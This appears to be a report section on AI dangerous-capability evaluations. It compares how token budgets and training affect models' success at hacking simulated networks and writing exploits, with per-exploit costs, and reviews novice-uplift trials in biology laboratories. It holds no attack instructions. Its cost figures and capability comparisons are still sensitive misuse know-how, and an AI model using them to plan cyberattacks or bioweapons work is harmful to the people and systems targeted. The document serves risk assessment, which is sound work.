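Counting only the price of tokens can understate the cost per success. In a July review of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) recommends counting every expense, such as the cost of running an experiment. For an attacker, a full count would include preparation, human labour and the risk of getting caught.

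### From two hours to fourteen

AISI also reports its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, bases the human times on timed expert attempts for more than a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. Until then, AISI had limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

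In July, AISI reported that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened frontier models' time horizon on cyberattack tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in time horizons for models from the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. The apparent speed of progress therefore depends on how much inference the testers allow.

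The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's collection took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the 14-hour estimate is longer than any of them. AISI also said in May that it could not calculate a horizon without the 2.5-million-token limit because models succeeded too often. The July estimate used a statistical method that can produce a number even when models succeed that often.

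The 2-hour estimate for the frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens is also doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with the May tests. Under the same token limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI may have derived the July estimates from longer runs by counting only the successes within the first 2.5 million tokens. METR warns that an agent may choose a different strategy when it expects a larger token budget, and that the size of this effect is unknown. If a model with 50 million tokens works more slowly, its early progress understates what it could do under a 2.5-million-token limit, and the gain from 2 to 14 hours is partly an artefact.

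But longer tasks do need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a person takes to do the task. Token use grew as a power of that time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. At 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes twice the tokens, and at 0.7 it takes about 1.6 times as many. Since even the successful runs with the fewest tokens follow this pattern, the extra tokens seem to be needed for the work rather than wasted. But AISI's rough scale of millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's rises faster than either exponent implies, so neither exponent is a safe guide to attacks that would take people weeks.

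### "The Last Ones"

An attack on a company chains together many skills that capture-the-flag tasks test one at a time. To measure how well models can do this, AISI built a simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on it, from exploring the network to taking it over, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts with access to it. A model gets credit for each step it completes, so testers can see how far it got even when it fails.

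No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 30 million tokens would cost about $26 at the same rate. But Opus 4.6 did not finish the attack, and Mythos Preview, the first model that did, may cost more per token.

A minimum like this limits what an attacker can gain from repeated attempts. If the minimum holds, a thousand attempts of 5 million tokens each would all fail, despite using 5 billion tokens in total. The model needs what it finds in one part of the network when it moves to the next, and a fresh attempt starts without those findings. McFadyen and colleagues found a milder version of this effect on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that models do by typing commands into a computer. Dividing a budget among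 ten attempts beat a single long attempt only once the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens.

The observed minimum token count comes from a few runs on one network. AISI ran most models 5 or 10 times at the full budget of 100 million tokens, so it could easily have missed a rare success that used fewer tokens. A later model may also need fewer tokens.

### Newer models gain more from the same budget

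In March, AISI noted that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently, because many older models soon lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes. The newer models in the experiment kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little.

The July trends give a rough idea of how quickly the effect of a larger token budget grew. If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 80 days, about the middle of The Decoder's range, it doubled about 4.6 times in a year. The horizon at 20 times as many tokens, with a trend 60% steeper, would have doubled about 7.3 times. The ratio between the two horizons would then have grown by a factor of about 6.7 over the year, which is nearly all of the sevenfold ratio at the frontier in July. By this calculation, the larger budget would hardly have lengthened the horizon of the best models a year earlier.

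Training and inference compute therefore multiply each other's effects on these tasks, so a better-trained model gains more from each extra token. A well-trained model on a small budget shows only part of what it can do, and an old model may still fail even with a huge budget.

This also limits how far a misuser can make up for a weaker model by spending more. METR sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for their predecessors at any price. If newer models only did the same work with fewer tokens, anyone with an older one could catch up by paying for more tokens. To distinguish these possibilities, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement: solving tasks that earlier models could not, solving tasks more consistently, and solving them with fewer tokens. On the cyber tasks, newer models improved in all three ways. The first two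 kinds of improvement were largest on the hardest cyber tasks, and across all the benchmarks they mattered more than savings in tokens.

Results from later in 2026 follow the same pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on 226 challenges that use real software and devices with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. At the same price per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost much less. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class.

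Like the benchmark statistics, none of these comparisons separates the effect of training compute from that of better data and methods. AISI also finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection of tasks.

### Networks without defenders

"The Last Ones" has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but does not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. The lack of defences matters especially when judging the value of a large budget, because a mistake in the simulation only uses up tokens and a model can keep trying for as long as somebody pays. On a real network, each further action gives defenders another chance to notice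 the intruder and shut it out, so a longer run could even lower the attacker's chances.

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Better security raised the price of an attack well above the March average of $10 per attempt, but a lone amateur could still afford it.

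An amateur could not get these results just by paying for them, because AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which members of the public can't do. Constantin also reports a misconfiguration in the test.

The choice of scaffold could also distort the results. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from its scaffold rather than the models, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget. Evidence from software tasks suggests that elaborate scaffolds add little. In February, METR (2026) compared Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. OpenAI's equivalent tool, Codex, beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% of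 resamples. Neither tool was designed for attacks, so a skilled attacker might still build something better than AISI's setup.

### Where longer runs stop helping

Outside hacking, the benefit of a large budget varies widely. HealthBench tests a model's answers in medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on its harder questions from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and scores rose by only about 0.3 points. The scores of all six models they tested had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. AISI notes that extra compute does little where feedback is weak or absent. A model can't test its answer to a medical question as it could test a program.

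Yet the same models could produce better answers than they did in one long run. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best of them, the share of conversations with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. Picking out the best answer required a grader who had the doctors' criteria, so somebody with the expertise to judge the answers could benefit from inference that would be useless to a novice.

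On some software tasks, larger budgets also stop improving results. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens, its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models fix problems in real software projects, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from about 16 to 30 million tokens raised the score by 0.3 percentage points. AISI cites METR's results as a reason not to assume that its own findings hold for all software engineering.

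Part of the difference is that the tests start at different token budgets. AISI found that scores on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens, so at METR's starting point of 8 million, models may already have had most of the tokens they could use. Models can use far more tokens on longer projects. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding whole programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

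### Why benchmark statistics show plateaus

AISI's curves for hacking performance were still rising at 50 million tokens, whereas the benchmark scores that Ruiloba Portilla collected levelled off. One reason is that those scores came from a changing mix of models, while each AISI curve tracks one model as its token budget grows.

Exam questions and hacking tasks also differ in length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why inference costs rise: models take on longer tasks, or they use more compute on a task of a given length. An exam question is short, so a model can only use extra tokens to think for longer or try again. Hacking tasks can take anywhere from minutes to many hours, so each increase in the budget makes more of the longer ones feasible. The average score can therefore keep rising even if giving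 a task more tokens than it needs helps little.

The testing method strongly affects scores on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks behind the plateaus. Testers usually stop a model at 64,000 tokens or fewer, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million and let the models submit many answers to the same question. Scores rose about 15 percentage points above those at the usual budget when the models were told whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, scores rose about 8 points, and five of the six models levelled off before they reached 5 million tokens. In hacking, the target often provides such feedback.

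## Comparisons of differently trained models on the same cyber tasks

Testers can also give different models the same task to see roughly what better training adds. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners. It was far better at attacking software than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

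Attacking software usually takes two skills. An attacker first has to find a flaw, a mistake in the code that lets someone make the software misbehave. The attacker then has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do harm, such as taking control of the computer. Better training and more inference compute don't help equally with both skills.

### 181 exploits against two

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two Anthropic models at writing exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the web browser Firefox. In an earlier test, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

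In a second test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure the model could cause on a scale of five severity levels. Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

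The result of ten against none leaves the size of the gap uncertain. A model that takes control of three programs on average in such a test has about a 5% chance of taking control of none, so the true gap could be as small as ten to three. With one run per entry point, the test also can't show whether Opus 4.6 would have succeeded after many attempts on the same program.

The Firefox gap is far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic's system card, its technical report on the model, gives the number of attempts as 250, so Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time. If Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in 250 attempts and its attempts were independent, it would need about 160 attempts to have a 72% chance of at least one success. By this estimate, the newer model's training improved results as much as increasing the older model's inference by a little over two orders of magnitude.

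### What Anthropic's test left out

In the Firefox test, every attempt started from one of 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed the flaws in the next version. Anthropic removed the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an exploit can do, along with other layers of protection, so none of the 181 exploits could have taken over a normal browser by itself. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody has independently replicated it (Help Net Security, *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*).

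Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crash Mythos Preview started from. Anthropic reran the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Altogether it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

This weakens the estimate of 160 attempts. If Opus 4.6 had no chance of exploiting the other three flaws, more attempts would only have produced more exploits for the one flaw it could already exploit. Those might be enough for an attacker who needs only one way in, but they would be no help once someone fixed that flaw.

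AISI provides independent evidence from tests that gave each model the same budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished the attack on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI tested a later checkpoint of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

Each checkpoint made only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. But the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. These two checkpoints are probably the closest available comparison between a model and the same model with further training, although outsiders don't know what Anthropic changed.

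Mythos Preview soon lost its lead on "The Last Ones." OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts that spring, and by July an early version of Claude Opus 5 had finished it in 8 of 10, according to AISI findings that Anthropic published in the Opus 5 system card.

### Training compute is only part of the difference

None of these comparisons isolates training compute either. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the ability followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's models had begun to improve faster across all subjects, and the causes the company could identify were specific advances by human researchers. Anthropic keeps the details confidential. Some of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 therefore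 probably comes from better methods.

Better methods can make a model more dangerous without moving it over the training compute threshold that a law uses to identify dangerous models. Someone with access to the model can misuse its abilities regardless of where they came from.

### What the searches cost

Mythos Preview's best-known discovery is a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues found it in about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but no one could have known in advance which run would succeed, so someone looking for a similar flaw would have to pay for the whole search. That would cost about twice the budget of a lone professional on RAND's scale, but only about 2% of a criminal group's.

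The same search produced several dozen other findings, so an attacker who could use any of them would have paid a few hundred dollars for each. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

Writing exploits could cost much more per attempt with Mythos Preview than with GPT-5.5. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get towards full control using 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. According to the news site gentic.news, 122 attempts with Mythos Preview cost $36,428, while 123 with GPT-5.5 cost $3,075. Mythos Preview scored 9.9 out of 16, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5.5.

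Dividing those bills by the number of flaws each model fully exploited gives surprisingly similar costs, roughly $1,700 to $2,300 per flaw for Mythos Preview and $1,500 to $3,100 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 flaws by gentic.news's count, or 16 to 18 according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester. GPT-5.5 fully exploited one or two.

An attacker who needed only one of the 41 might therefore have paid about the same with either model. But spending twelve times as much on GPT-5.5 might only have produced more exploits for the same one or two.

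### Can cheaper models find the same flaws?

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, argues that much of this work doesn't require a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's Stanislav Fort gave eight smaller models the relevant pieces of code for two flaws that Anthropic had publicised.

All eight models recognised the first flaw, which lets an attacker take complete control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system. The eight included gpt-oss-20b, which costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw but did not have them build or test anything.

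*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing the code, and that AISLE's prompt about OpenBSD also hinted at the error. Anthropic, by contrast, had essentially just told Mythos Preview to find a flaw in the program.

A follow-up test by Fort also shows that recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code proves little by itself. Fort gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code three times each, and three models wrongly reported a flaw every time. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run on both versions. A model that reports a flaw in whatever code it is given would produce an overwhelming number of false reports in a search of a whole operating system.

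*Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools. Semgrep asked five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for flaws in the whole files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD errors. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw in eight runs.

They did better when Semgrep gave them only the function with the error, a short, self-contained piece of code. Opus 4.6 then recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs but fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in just one.

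Semgrep's experiment shows that narrowing the search helps, but it gives little evidence of how much better Mythos Preview is, because the company didn't test Mythos Preview on the same files. Eight runs are also very few compared with the thousand in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, although Anthropic spread those over many files. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has about a 6% chance of failing all eight.

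AISLE's *System Over Model* then tested whether software, rather than a person, could select the relevant code. Small models worked through entire codebases and repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE didn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way. The FreeBSD flaw is a textbook mistake and the OpenBSD one is subtle, so many cheap runs may work well for simple flaws and poorly for difficult ones.

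*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites an experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow, in which small models found the same flaws as large ones when they ran several times instead of once. LiveOverflow didn't measure false alarms, so the small models might have needed far more human checking.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. AISLE argues that the system around the model matters most, and it sells such a system. Semgrep reports that the kind of scanning it sells improves a model's search.

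### Better models or bigger budgets?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is somewhat uncertain, but Epoch AI has no doubt that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

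The two models had looked equal on other tests. On AISI's hardest isolated tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used the weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and that scores on several benchmarks had become too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

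The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Results from the curl project come closer to separating the effect of the model from the effect of spending, because other AI tools had already searched its code. Curl, a program for transferring data, is one of the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools.

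Firefox is a counterexample. Its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attributes 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had also searched Firefox earlier, and Anthropic had reported 112 bugs from that search. Firefox is far more complicated than curl, so it probably had more left to find. Without knowing what each search cost, we can't tell how many of the 271 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found on the same budget.

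Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. The claim about judging seriousness now looks doubtful. Help Net Security reports figures from Echo, another company that sells security products, on 27 flaws that Mythos Preview found and that are listed in the public catalogue. The model had rated eight of them as critical, but outside reviewers upheld only one of those ratings.

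Checking findings can take more effort than producing them. By late May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects, and outside firms had reviewed only 1,900. They confirmed 91% of those, though Anthropic may have sent them the most promising ones. An attacker with a model that can write exploits needs fewer human reviewers, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Better training in exploit writing can therefore reduce the effort needed to search for flaws.

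### Equal at finding, unequal at exploiting

The difference between the two skills is clearer in Anthropic's later models. The table combines results from the Opus 5 system card and the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The first two columns of results come from a newer version of the test on open-source programs, with about 830 entry points, and the third comes from the Firefox test. The last column gives the number of ExploitBench runs that ended in a complete exploit.

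| Model | Found a flaw | Full control | Firefox exploits (of 250) | ExploitBench (of 410) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 | 222 |

Opus 5 and the two Mythos models found flaws at almost the same rate, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of about four times as many programs as Opus 5 and wrote nearly twice as many Firefox exploits. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks.

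The rates of finding flaws may be similar partly because Anthropic chose entry points where it already knew a crash was possible, and models that find 80% of those may have little room left to improve. Opus 4.8 found only half as many, so better training clearly helps with finding flaws too, at least up to a point.

More inference doesn't seem to close the gap in exploit writing. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of known flaws, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw but fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5, the better exploit writer, gained more from the extra time, much as newer models gained more from larger token budgets in AISI's experiments.

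If a model is capable of writing an exploit, spending money on attempts can still produce one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes a test in which AI systems, including one using OpenAI's older GPT-5.2, wrote more than 40 working exploits. A typical attempt cost about $30, and the hardest exploit took just over three hours and cost about $50.

These results suggest that writing exploits depends more on the model, while finding flaws depends more on how much someone spends and how well they organise the search, as long as the model can recognise the flaw when it reaches the right code.

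The newest OpenAI models make the division less clear. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the benchmark's software flaws during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. It took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far fewer tokens.

GPT-6 Astra was also better at finding flaws. In Irregular's tests on real software and devices, it discovered and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Many of those challenges required both finding and exploiting flaws, so the results don't show how much each skill improved. On Irregular's separate tasks about evading detection, the two models scored about the same, 52% and 51%.

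OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, which means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Attackers can use flaws that have already been fixed, because anyone can study a published fix and computers without it remain vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to the code that fixed it. In one case, it produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of a Linux computer, in under a day and for less than $2,000. Work of this kind would traditionally have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. To attack computers that nobody has updated, an attacker may therefore need only the ability to write exploits, which depends more on the model than the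 ability to find flaws does.

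## Tests and human trials in biology and chemistry

Larger token budgets help in hacking partly because a computer can check each attempt immediately. Someone making a biological or chemical weapon has to do much of the work in a laboratory, where every attempt takes materials, time and skill. The findings on hacking may therefore not apply to these weapons.

### Slow and ambiguous feedback

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives two reasons why AI has become dangerous faster in hacking than in other fields. Hacking happens entirely on computers, and AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as programming. Progress in biology usually depends on access to materials and laboratories. The slow feedback from laboratory work holds back training as well as inference, because reinforcement learning needs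 a quick way to tell good results from bad ones.

Suppose a model writes 100 plans for an experiment, five of which would work, and a person can try one plan a week. If the person can't tell which plans would work, finding one takes about 17 weeks on average. Generating another 100 plans of the same quality doesn't shorten the wait. A better model that gets half its plans right would cut it to about two weeks. Extra inference can still help if the model uses it to correct or rank the plans before anyone tries them, but then the model has to detect its own mistakes without test results.

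Failures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes routine laboratory work as including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. If a plan has a 50% chance of being correct, and a novice succeeds with a correct plan 40% of the time, there is still a 37.5% chance after one failure that the plan was correct. The novice can't tell from that failure whether to change the plan or try it again.

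### Novices at the computer

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unclear how much of this knowledge an untrained person could use.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a technical background alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one task, either with AI or with only the internet.

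Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase to about three and a half times the original level. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

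The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. The models answered from a single prompt, whereas the novices could question several models at length. Much of this extra inference was wasted, probably because the novices couldn't tell which answers were right. Models also gained almost nothing from larger inference budgets on HealthBench's medical questions.

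On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. Their scores improved as they kept working on most task sets. AI made no clear difference on a virology task for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. About 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards.

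AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar gain in written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet. AISI judges such protocols against a scoring guide and has confirmed in a laboratory that some work. But as CSIS points out, the result concerns writing a protocol rather than carrying it out.

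### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on harmless tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The models had their safety filters switched off.

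Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet but no AI (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, nor was it for any single task. The largest gap was on a basic laboratory skill, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group mastered.

The trial can't rule out a useful effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

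Hong and colleagues checked whether participants who used more tokens did better, but they ran this check only for the basic skill. Heavier use was associated with slightly higher odds of success, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with both a small decrease and a large increase. Participants chose how much to use the models, so those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

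The heaviest user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, whereas AISI allowed up to 50 million for a single hacking attempt. The trial therefore measured what novices gain from ordinary conversations with a model, and provides little evidence of what a model could add by working on the problem alone for days.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller trial with a similar problem, randomly divided ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, into a group with OpenAI's o1 and a group with only the internet. With so few people, the trial could detect only a very large effect.

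### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the disappointing results is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the trial's records. One task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having made the right choices. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

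The people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. Still, many participants failed before their practical skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

Better models have therefore removed part of the barrier. It is uncertain whether more inference compute could have done the same in 2025. The faulty step was computational, so a model with suitable software might have caught its own error, but the comparison can't test this because it is between models from different years.

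Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since over half of the internet group learned the basic skill without a teacher or AI. However, very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and materials that a real misuser would have to obtain.

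According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement. A fivefold improvement is well above the 2.62-fold upper estimate for the models of mid-2025.

A state weapons programme would employ trained biologists. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a written planning exercise in which biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully viable. Experts may gain more from extra inference than novices do, because they are better at judging which of a model's suggestions are worth testing in the laboratory.

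### Scores across model generations

AISI has tracked models' answers to two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022, overtook them in early 2024, and were about 60% above them in 2025, a score of around 61%. In chemistry, models were still catching up to the experts but improving quickly.

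In late 2024, models began to produce protocols that AISI judged feasible. By 2025, they were up to 90% better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, but they struggled to complete a multi-step design task from start to finish.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship was highly capable in biology but not distinctly more so than earlier models, doing better on some tests and worse on others. The same model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network for less than half its predecessor's median cost, so a new generation can improve at hacking without improving comparably in biology.

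These comparisons provide little evidence about the relative value of training and inference compute. AISI reports its scores by model release date, so, like the hacking comparisons, they don't isolate the effect of training compute. AISI's hacking tests varied the token budget of a single model, but none of the novice trials did. An exchange rate between training and inference compute taken from mathematics or hacking would therefore be a guess for biological weapons.

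### Specialised biology models

Some of the most capable AI systems in biology are specialised models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 specialised biological tools released since 2019.

One of the largest is Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences. Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, gives its training data as roughly 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Its larger version has about 40 billion weights. If each base pair counts as one token, the usual formula gives:

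training ≈ 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a fifth of the European Union's AI Act threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet researchers have used models of this kind to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. CSIS reports that the researchers generated thousands of candidates, made and tested nearly 300, and found 16 that worked.

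A rule based only on training compute could easily miss such a model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) raises the same concern about small general models that run on ordinary hardware. But low training compute doesn't make the ability available to everyone. The bacteriophage project needed expert researchers, further training of the models, computer filtering and extensive laboratory work, and about 95% of the tested candidates still failed.

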